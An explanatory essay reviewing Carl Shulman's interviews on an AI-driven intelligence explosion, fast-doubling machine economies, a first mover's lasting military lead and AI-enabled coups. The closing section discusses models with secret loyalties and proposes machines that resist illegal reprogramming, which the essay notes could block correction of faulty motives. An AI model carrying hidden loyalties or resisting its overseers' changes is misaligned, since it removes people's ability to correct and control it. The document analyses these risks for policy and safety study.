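# Carl Shulman's interviews on the economy and politics after AGI

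## The interviews, and how AI could speed up its own development

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how advanced artificial intelligence would affect the economy, politics and war. When he gave the first of these interviews, he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the newsletter *Unveiling the future of AI intelligence*, he has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended New York University's law school, and previously worked at an investment firm and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk.

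Shulman described a world with AGI in four podcast interviews, which total about twelve and a half hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can learn to do all the work that people can do, including management, research and the control of robots. Dwarkesh Patel released the first interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), on 14 June. It lasts 2 hours 44 minutes and covers AI research by AI, the growth of a robot industry, and alignment. The second came out later that month, lasts 3 hours 7 minutes and deals mostly with how AI could seize power. Robert Wiblin hosted the other two for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024) came out on 27 June and lasts 4 hours 15 minutes. Part 2 came out on 5 July, lasts 2 hours 21 minutes and covers government and politics.

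Remarks in the 2024 episodes suggest that Wiblin recorded them around the end of 2023, so their forecasts probably date from about six months before release.

Both hosts praised Shulman's influence when they introduced him as their guest. Patel said that many former guests had got their biggest ideas from him, and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* credits him with greatly influencing how leaders in AGI picture the world they are creating.

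### How the loop runs

Most of Shulman's predictions start from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In 2023 people did that research. Shulman counted low tens of thousands of them designing chips at Nvidia, more than 70,000 at TSMC, which makes the chips, and thousands or tens of thousands working on AI itself.

If AI can take over some of those jobs, doubling the number of chips also doubles the staff, because twice as many copies of the AI worker can run. The larger staff finds better algorithms and chip designs, which allow more copies or more capable ones, and the staff grows again.

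Better algorithms matter more than better chips at first. A new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve the chips already in data centres, whereas a lab can install a better algorithm on all its chips at once. This is why people are interested in the software-only feedback loop, the part of an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms alone.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Shulman judges from the history of chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers a period in which computing per dollar improved a million-fold while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Shulman, who had done an early version of the same analysis at MIRI, emphasizes how much performance grew relative to effort, whereas many readers took the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress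 was running down. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so each doubling of effort produced between four and five doublings of performance. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips, one of those doublings offsets the extra difficulty and the rest speed up progress. He thought the ratio had fallen somewhat as chips neared physical limits. For software, he cited work by Tamay Besiroglu, in which the research workforce took several years to double, and data from the research group Epoch AI, in which algorithmic efficiency doubled in less than a year.

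AI could start to speed up its own development substantially before it matches people at everything. Many products raise productivity slightly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman gives the example of the fax machine, which might add 0.1% to office work, too little to cause explosive progress. He looks for the point at which AI contributes about as much as the human staff, raising their productivity by 50 to 100%. On his figures, software efficiency was doubling roughly every eight months. Help on that scale might cut the doubling time to four months, and the resulting better AI might then raise productivity by 200%.

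Fairly weak AI could speed up AI development because it is cheap to run. A lab can run a mediocre model thousands of times in place of one worker and take a majority vote among its answers. It can also have the model write a billion programming exercises with automatic tests, which no lab would pay people to do. AI that equals the best specialists in every respect would come much later, "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion," as Shulman put it. Factories in 2023 made tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip ran such an AI around the clock, he estimates, it would do the work of 40 or more existing researchers, and the workforce would grow from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

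### Why he expected AI to get good enough

The loop won't start if AI stays poor at research, but Shulman expects it to improve, partly because of evidence from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved the brains of many species and counted the cell nuclei to find how many neurons each had. Her counts fit the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn. Shulman compares this to a bigger model with a longer training run.

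Patel asked why other animals did not grow large brains if brains are so useful. Shulman answered mostly that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. A small animal with even odds of dying in any three months has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving a 30-month childhood, so a long period of learning is almost never worthwhile. Our ancestors were large and long-lived, and language and tools gave them more to learn from each other. Even then the gains could disappear, as when the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost fishing techniques it had once known. An AI training run does not face predators, and its cost rises roughly in line with its length.

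This is decent evidence that no mysterious extra ingredient separates human brains from those of other apes. It is weaker evidence about how much computing power AGI takes, because brains still learned more efficiently than AI models. Shulman used a cruder argument for timing. He spread his probability for how much computation AGI would take roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude between an insect's brain and the whole of evolution. AI companies looked set to cross about half of the remaining range in ten years or so, so he put about half of his probability on AGI arriving in that period.

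He also described how the bet could fail. Companies might spend a hundred billion dollars on training, hire all the physicists and programmers willing to switch fields, and still not have AI that can drive its own improvement. That shift of money and talent can happen only once, so further progress would then depend on ordinary economic growth.

### When the loop accelerates

A simple illustrative model makes the condition exact. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing power, and let E be the total research effort so far. Each doubling of E yields r doublings of S, so S = E^r. If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^((r−1)/r), so each doubling of efficiency multiplies that growth rate by 2^((r−1)/r). Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and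 slows when r is below 1.

| r | Growth rate multiplies by | Months for four successive doublings, if the first takes eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 8, 10.8, 14.5, 19.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 8, 5.7, 4.0, 2.8 |
| 2.6 | 1.53 | 8, 5.2, 3.4, 2.2 |

The last row is close to Shulman's view. He guessed that each doubling of software efficiency would take 25 to 35% more effort than the one before, which in this model means an r between about 2.3 and 3.1. With r fixed at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 27 months, so the model must break down before then. Shulman, too, expects gains to slow as algorithms approach the best that the existing chips allow, though he thinks AI would be far beyond human ability by that stage.

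*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) centers its analysis on this r (R&D is research and development). Tom Davidson's work is not a fully independent check on Shulman's, because Shulman began the research that led to an earlier Davidson model and advised on that model.

### Objections, and what r might be

Everyone agrees that ideas get harder to find, but people disagree about how fast, which in these terms is a disagreement about the size of r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that some gains come only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. It also separates two ways in which better AI helps research: it gets more work out of the available computing power, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The weaker of the two limits progress, so AI that kept getting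 cheaper to run but never learned the last few research tasks would not produce an explosion.

Patel raised a version of this worry when he asked what good a million mediocre AI assistants would be if a handful of people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, produce the breakthroughs. Shulman agreed that there is "a lot of truth" in bottlenecks and that some researchers are worth more than ten average ones. But he argued that much of the work is engineering and experiment, and that handing the routine parts to AI frees the best people for the rest. The stronger the bottlenecks, he said, the more of the benefit comes late, near full AGI. This reply concedes quite a bit, since the early stages could disappoint for years without refuting him.

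Wiblin also suggested that extra intelligence might stop being worth much. Shulman answered that his argument barely relies on superhuman insight. He said a trillion-fold larger economy might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, but copies of an AI as good as the best human professionals would still multiply output.

Experiments are a harder problem for Shulman's argument. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, which requires chips, and a software-only loop doesn't add any chips. Patel asked how AI would get quick feedback if each trial cost ten million dollars. Shulman agreed that trials on very large models would be expensive, but expected AI researchers to learn more from small networks and short problems and then generalise. Much of the debate depends on whether that works. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four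 leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, which favours Shulman. But the study also finds that chips may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Past growth in chips may have inflated the estimates of r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithmic changes that pay off more as training runs grow, and that most software progress might really be better data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the possible size of the bias. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025, and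 finds that its 2025 algorithms would have needed about 3.3 times as much computing power as the 2026 run to match the result. Testing the new algorithms at the 2025 scale instead might show a gain of only 2.5 times. He concludes that the bias is real but small, relying on a guess about how often companies take such measurements, and asks them to publish the data.

Phil Trammell argued on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in July 2026 that limits on dividing up research and recombining the results could also cap progress, even with millions of virtual researchers. Shulman responded to a similar doubt in 2023 by saying that AI can also run faster than people, perhaps by 10 or 100 times, and that a lab would use part of its computing power for bigger and better models instead of more copies. But faster thinking does not shorten a training run, so his reply addresses coordination problems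 better than it addresses the shortage of chips.

Direct estimates of r don't settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and the measures of both research effort and results are poor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 review, judges that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion and calls the evidence on computing power mixed. Shulman's implied value of 2.3 or more therefore looks optimistic given the limited data.

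### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

The closest outside look at a lab comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's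 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would take a much larger boost to researchers' labour. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more chips, so if chips grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. She arrives at roughly ten after allowing for the easy ideas already used up. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve, but people are not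 good judges of their own speed.

Shulman's marker in 2023 was software efficiency doubling every four months instead of every eight. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic has probably passed it. That doesn't show that r is above 1, because handing research tasks to AI brings a burst of extra labour whatever r is. If r were 0.7, the burst would fade once there were no more tasks to hand over.

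Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were more impressed. Their group, the AI Futures Project, now expects that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely on benchmarks. He found that benchmark trends imply AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completes in real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google, at the same 80% success rate. The objection also has some force against the METR estimate, which rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

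OpenAI's figures show a sharper break, but its cause is less clear. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

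AI systems doing research could be the reason, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that fixing the problem released two years of gains from ordinary human research at once. This fits the record rather well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn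 to solve problems and write code. The steep stretch, which covers only about nine months, is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up but poor evidence that AI caused the speedup.

Google DeepMind's account has changed. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have had newer models in mind. Still, a measured trend deserves more weight than a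 remark in an interview, and Google's October figures are a reason not to treat Anthropic's experience as typical.

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) examines which links in the loop the Anthropic findings strengthen. He now considers the first link, from better models to more research labour, much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second, from more labour to more effective research, only slightly. A doubling of pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But it is compatible with a milder view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. He thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

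## How a machine economy could double in months, and why economists doubt it

An intelligence explosion would happen mostly inside data centres, but AI also has to work on physical things to change how much steel, housing or medicine the world produces. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that with AGI and robots it could double in well under a year, and perhaps eventually in a month or so.

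### Labour that investment can build

In standard growth models, output depends on labour and on capital, such as machines and buildings. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less output than the last. In a common textbook version, output is Y = K^α · L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is about one third. Doubling K alone raises output by only about 26%, while doubling both doubles output.

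AI and robots turn labour into something that factories can make. Investment then adds workers as well as machines, so returns no longer fall as machines accumulate. Output can grow as fast as the whole system copies itself, until it runs short of something it can't make, such as land or minerals. Human population growth, at about 1% a year, no longer limits the pace. Most economists' own models imply explosive growth (at least 30% a year) under these conditions, which is why Shulman finds their scepticism odd.

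### How quickly machines could pay for themselves

Shulman estimates how fast machines could copy themselves by calculating how long one must work to pay for another. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and had, by his estimate, roughly the raw computing power of a human brain, though less memory. If software let the chip do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or about twelve days.

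That price is based on chip factories running for years. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so expanding quickly would make chips more expensive. As a rough illustration, if TSMC had to recover the full $100 billion from three months of sales, on top of its usual revenue, and the price of the H100 rose in proportion, the chip would cost 6.7 times as much and take a little under three months to pay for itself. Doubling much faster than that would require cheaper factories, and this estimate leaves out construction time.

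Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000. A $100,000 robot doing $20-an-hour work around the clock would earn back its price in about seven months. Shulman thinks one robot with good enough software could replace several workers.

For energy, Shulman uses the energy payback time, the time a power source must run to return the energy used to make it. The best solar cells take less than a year, and thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about eight months. Doubling every month would take roughly a tenfold improvement. The true gap is larger, because the usual figures spread the energy used to build a solar factory over five or ten years of panels, and a rapid expansion has to supply that energy at the start. Shulman considers another tenfold gain reasonable because the price of solar panels fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. This is indirect evidence, since larger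 factories and cheaper labour can lower a panel's price without lowering the energy used to make it. Doubling every year would need much less new technology than doubling every month.

Living things copy themselves faster still. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that large animals spend much of their energy finding food. Farmed chickens, which have as much food as they want, outgrow wild adults in six weeks. Humans also need years of learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied at once. These examples show that fast copying is physically possible, but unlike a machine economy, living things can reproduce without complex equipment such as lithography machines.

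Some companies that make complicated things do grow quickly, and Shulman mentioned Tesla and Amazon, which grew by 30 to 50% a year. Wiblin doubted the comparison, because a growing company can hire people and buy parts from the rest of the economy. Shulman answered that Tesla had become a large part of world demand for its kind of battery, so somebody had to build new factories. He thinks chipmakers could expand faster than they do, but hold back because a slump after a building boom can bankrupt them.

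He also thought that TSMC was underestimating demand for AI. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said that server AI processors made up about 6% of revenue and would reach the "low teens" in five years. Shulman expected more, and he was proved right well before the five years were up. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), AI accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue. That category leaves out the ordinary processors included in the 2023 figure, so the comparison if anything understates his success. Zhang, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, writes that TSMC now expects its total revenue to grow by about 44% this year. Revenue also rises when chip prices rise, so physical output may have grown less.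 Even so, one of the world's most complex industries can expand at the pace Shulman described, though that pace is still far from doubling every month.

### The energy limit, and who would get the income

Energy would eventually limit growth on Earth. About 2×10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times what people now use. Capturing 5% of it would give each of 8 billion people about 1.25 million watts. Shulman assumes that mature technology will be as energy-efficient as biology, in which a human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on 100. Each person's share could then power 62,500 human brain equivalents or 12,500 human-sized robots, but not both.

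At $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, one such brain would do $876,000 worth of work, and 62,500 of them would do about $55 billion worth. Shulman rounds to 50,000 brains and values their work at "more than $50 billion", but 50,000 brains would do about $44 billion worth. None of these totals is a forecast of income, because nobody would pay $100 an hour for work so plentiful.

Reactors would not raise the Earth's limit much, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. Shulman says enough reactors would boil the oceans. Industry could keep growing by moving off the planet, since the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat. The thousandfold expansion to the Earth's limit would take ten months at a doubling a month, or ten years at a doubling a year.

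Human wages might be tiny compared with the machine economy's output, but Shulman isn't worried about poverty where citizens keep political power. Governments already redistribute a large part of what their countries produce, and some spend half of it. If output grew a hundredfold and governments kept their current rates, people would on average be about a hundred times richer. Redistribution might also do less harm than it does now. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but once natural resources limit growth, a government can auction the right to use them with little effect on how much anyone produces. Shulman imagines a person who could earn $500,000 a year by working but receive $100 million from a share of resource revenue, and he thinks voters would find that choice easy.

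The argument works better within countries than between them, because governments redistribute little to foreigners. Shulman notes that land per person varies widely, with about 8,000 people per square kilometre in Singapore and two or three in Canada and Australia. But most of the Earth's surface belongs to no state, and a treaty could allocate rights to release heat according to population. That would require a new agreement, whereas his domestic argument requires only that governments keep redistributing as they do now. A dictatorship that no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers might stop doing so.

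### Why growth hasn't sped up, and what could slow it

If such a transformation is coming within decades, growth should perhaps have started to rise already. Wiblin noted that it has been flat or falling for 50 years, despite computers. Shulman answered that computers could do only a small part of the economy's work, so the rest of the economy soon limited the gains from more computing. Each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI takes on more kinds of work. Until recently, chips also had little total computing power compared with human brains. Adding 10 million H100s to a world of 8 billion people, and counting each chip as roughly one brain, increases the total by about 0.1%. These points explain how fast growth could follow slow growth, but they don't show that it will.

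Governments might also prevent the expansion, as they did with nuclear power. Safety rules made reactors too expensive in most countries, even though coal and gas kill far more people. Shulman thinks the comparison is misleading because France got fairly cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the world with it, and going without civilian reactors left no country militarily helpless. A country that welcomed robot factories could raise its income a hundredfold and then export what they made. He suggests that the United Arab Emirates might do so if the United States held back, and other governments would then feel pressure to follow.

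Shulman accepts that the great powers might agree to slow down, perhaps to a doubling every year instead of every month, and was willing to debate odds from 10% to 90%. His argument about regulatory havens is weakest at the beginning. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC is the biggest user of those machines, so a few governments could keep a haven from getting started.

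A step that takes a fixed amount of time, however many workers are available, could also slow growth. Pregnancy is the standard example, and it helps limit human population growth to about 4% a year. Shulman takes this kind of objection seriously but hasn't found an industrial process that would stop fast growth. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, and simulation can replace some of them, as the program AlphaFold does by predicting the shapes of proteins.

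Chip factories are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. On TSMC's Q2 2026 earnings call, Wei said that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". A growing machine economy could copy existing factories, which is faster. Zhang reports that in October TSMC announced another factory for its established 3-nanometre technology and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later.

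Shulman expects AI to shorten such projects by supplying unlimited engineering skill and keeping work going day and night. Skill shortages do cause delays. In 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. But cutting 15 months to one would probably require a different kind of factory as well as good engineers, so chips are a stronger objection to monthly doubling than Shulman allows.

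### The Baumol effect

Shulman thinks economists' main objection is the Baumol effect, in which sectors whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending and so hold back total growth. Farming once made up most of the economy, but farmers became so productive that food is now a small expense, and making it even cheaper would add little to the economy. Similarly, if AI made most things nearly free, spending would shift to whatever it couldn't make.

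A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let X be the output of everything that AI can automate and H the output of everything that only humans can provide, both starting at 1. Total output is Y = [a·X^ρ + (1−a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where 1−a is the human-only share of the economy at the start and ρ describes how easily one kind of output replaces the other. The more negative ρ is, the harder that replacement is. If ρ is negative and H stays fixed, a·X^ρ approaches zero as X grows without limit, so total output can't exceed (1−a)^(1/ρ).

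| Human-only share at the start | Highest output if ρ = −0.5 | Highest output if ρ = −1 | Highest output if ρ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |

A sector that starts at 1% of the economy can stop growth early, but only if people are very reluctant to accept substitutes for it. With ρ at −4, tripling everything else would raise the human-only sector from 1% of spending to 45%. It is hard to think of a service that people want that badly but spend so little on today. Shulman's extreme example is a society that cares only about time with the original Mona Lisa. The assumption that H is fixed is also pessimistic, because people who lost other jobs could move into human-only work.

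Many economists place management or marketing in the human-only sector, but AGI by definition can learn to do the jobs people do. If the law required a human to approve decisions, Shulman expects that person to sign whatever the AI recommended. Others doubt that robots will ever be dexterous enough. If they never are, AI could direct people in manual work, which would still allow a large expansion before there were too few workers.

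The objection that people will prefer human service is harder to dismiss. Shulman discusses the claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny, which he tentatively attributes to Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. He argues that a good one would be available day and night, teach as well as the best tutor and handle medical emergencies. A human nanny would also be expensive in a world where everyone was rich. If incomes were roughly equal, an hour of someone's time would cost about what you earn in an hour, and few parents would look after another family's child all day to pay for worse care of their own. Shulman notes that billionaires could wait on each other at dinner but don't. The argument is persuasive about child care but less so about sport or live music, where much of the appeal is that a person is doing it.

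Shulman recommends *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. He says it shows that growth stays modest only under rather implausible assumptions about what people value. Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious. They find that none of the objections decisively rules out explosive growth, and that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed growth up about tenfold. But they think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI, how quickly it will automate work, or whether land, energy and capital will run short.

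The case for slow growth is much stronger if automation stays partial for a long time. In the model, if AI leaves half of the economy to humans and ρ is −1, even unlimited automated output would only double total output. Spread over 30 years, that adds a little over two percentage points to annual growth. Some economists expect even less. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported in September 2026 that Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion thinks AI could add 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In a country growing at 2% a year, that would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to about 23. Whether the gain lasts would depend on competition policy, schools and labour markets keeping up.

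Shulman thinks many economists reject explosive growth because they picture something like current AI, and because they have spent so long correcting the public's fear that machines destroy jobs. He says some changed their minds after they considered AI that could do every job. His explanation may well account for their first reactions, but it doesn't address doubts that the last jobs will be automated soon.

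Programming shows how automating only part of the work can limit the gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With ρ at −1, the model would produce those two numbers if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only 56% unless the rest of the work sped up too. Shulman would expect this pattern before AGI, so the finding counts against quick gains from today's AI more than against his longer-run view.

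The share of computer work that AI can do is rising fast. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This suggests that AI probably won't take long to learn most desk jobs, although freelance projects come with a clear brief. They also involve no physical work, and robots are still the least proven part of Shulman's forecast.

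Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the transition would more likely than not have at least clearly begun within 20 years, by the early 2040s. He was less sure how much of the early acceleration would come from software alone and how much would have to wait for new chips.

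## How power could shift between states, within states and to AI

When a machine economy doubles quickly, a country that starts slightly earlier can get far ahead. If two countries begin with the same industry, but one gets AGI and robots a year before the other and its equipment doubles every month, it will have 2^12, or 4,096, times as much equipment as its rival by the time the rival starts. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that such a lead could last indefinitely, even if the rival later got technology just as good.

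### How a year's lead could become permanent

Once energy and minerals limited growth, a country's strength would depend on how much of them it controlled, and a latecomer would find most of them taken. The leader wouldn't have to invade anyone, because it could expand into unowned oceans and space.

The faster the growth, the larger the advantage from a given lead. If both countries grow at the same pace once they start, a lead of length L gives the leader roughly 2^(L/d) times as much equipment as its rival, where d is the doubling time. The last column assumes each country claims unowned resources in proportion to its equipment.

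| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from a one-year lead | Leader's share of unowned resources |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (today's pace) | 1.05 times | 51% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

If the leader's equipment doubled every month, it would reach the Earth's energy limit before its rival had started, and would have to expand into space to keep growing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, but Shulman doubts that anyone would be strong enough to remove the leader's machines. Doubling every year is more plausible given how long chip factories take to build, and it would leave the leader with only twice as much equipment as its rival. The rival would then be in a bad but not hopeless position, unless the year's lead also gave the leader much better weapons.

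Shulman thinks it would, and that even nuclear weapons might not protect the rival. These weapons deter an attack now because some would survive it and could be used to strike back. A country with vastly more equipment could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and better analysis of sensor data could reveal hidden submarines and mobile launchers. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which weapons a few decades more advanced gave the American-led coalition a casualty ratio that he roughly puts at hundreds to one in its favor.

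This argument is more convincing about the end of such a race than about the middle. For the first months, the rival's missiles would still work and its leaders could foresee the outcome. Wiblin suggested that they might treat the expansion almost as a hostile act. War could therefore be most likely before the leading state was safe from retaliation.

Shulman proposes that the blocs make deals before anyone knows who will win. Each would probably hate being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others, so all should be willing to give up the chance of dominance.

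Shulman uses the Netherlands as an example. The country is home to ASML, and American export controls on chips depend heavily on Dutch cooperation. But American companies build the leading AI models under American law. He thinks Dutch politicians should ask now for treaty assurances that the United States won't seize unowned resources or use AI to interfere in other countries' elections. He thinks they should also ask for inspectors in American data centres, and develop enough AI expertise at home to judge what the inspectors find. It makes sense to ask early, because the Dutch would lose their leverage if AI could design a replacement for ASML's machines.

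Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from switching to a different model once it had the advantage. Shulman wants the treaty to bind the leading AI models as well as the government, so that the models would refuse to help break it. That would require a way to check what a model will do.

The great powers have not got nearly this far. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentions this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human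 control of military SI...* (2026). A spoken promise is hard to verify or enforce, and this one does not specify which humans would be in control.

### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them usually refuse. In a stable democracy, soldiers and officials expect to obey the law, and the losing party accepts defeat because it expects decent treatment and another chance to win. Even dictators rely on other people to keep power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups*. Automated forces would replace the people who might refuse. Wiblin noted that a military whose machines all obeyed one general would be extremely unstable.

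Shulman therefore wants the machines to refuse illegal orders, as conscientious soldiers do now. They should also resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a plotter could make them stop refusing. He would require a supermajority, including the opposition, to approve the motives that developers give these systems, and he wants the different sides to audit them together. The US Federal Election Commission, which draws its members from both main parties, is a small precedent.

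Shulman also wants courts that can rule on violations immediately, and perhaps more frequent elections. If the transition is fast enough, a single government could hold office throughout. He compares this to electing a British prime minister in 1800 and still having him in charge today. Wiblin thought changing the election schedule in the United States would require a constitutional amendment. In Britain, Parliament could order more frequent elections by a simple majority, but a new majority could cancel them.

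These rules work best when everyone knows what the law requires. In some Latin American crises, the president and congress have opposed each other, the supreme court has been divided, and the army has ended up choosing between president and congress. A machine army would face the same choice. Shulman proposes working through such cases beforehand, with help from AI, and getting broad agreement on what the machines should do. That would reduce surprises, but people who write constitutions already try to foresee crises and often fail.

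Resistance to reprogramming is also risky. A machine that resists illegal changes has to judge which changes are illegal, and if its motives were faulty, that resistance could stop people from correcting them. Shulman accepts that his plan depends on solving alignment first.

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt a coup are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They warn that a few senior officials could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems more widely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which Shulman did not propose in the interviews.

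Using several independent suppliers would make it less likely that most of an army secretly answers to someone else. If each supplier has a 10% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its models, an army supplied by one company has a 10% chance of being entirely disloyal. If three independent companies supply a third each, the chance that most of the army is disloyal falls to 2.8%, although the chance that at least some of it is rises to 27%. The benefit shrinks if all three use the same training data or software tools.

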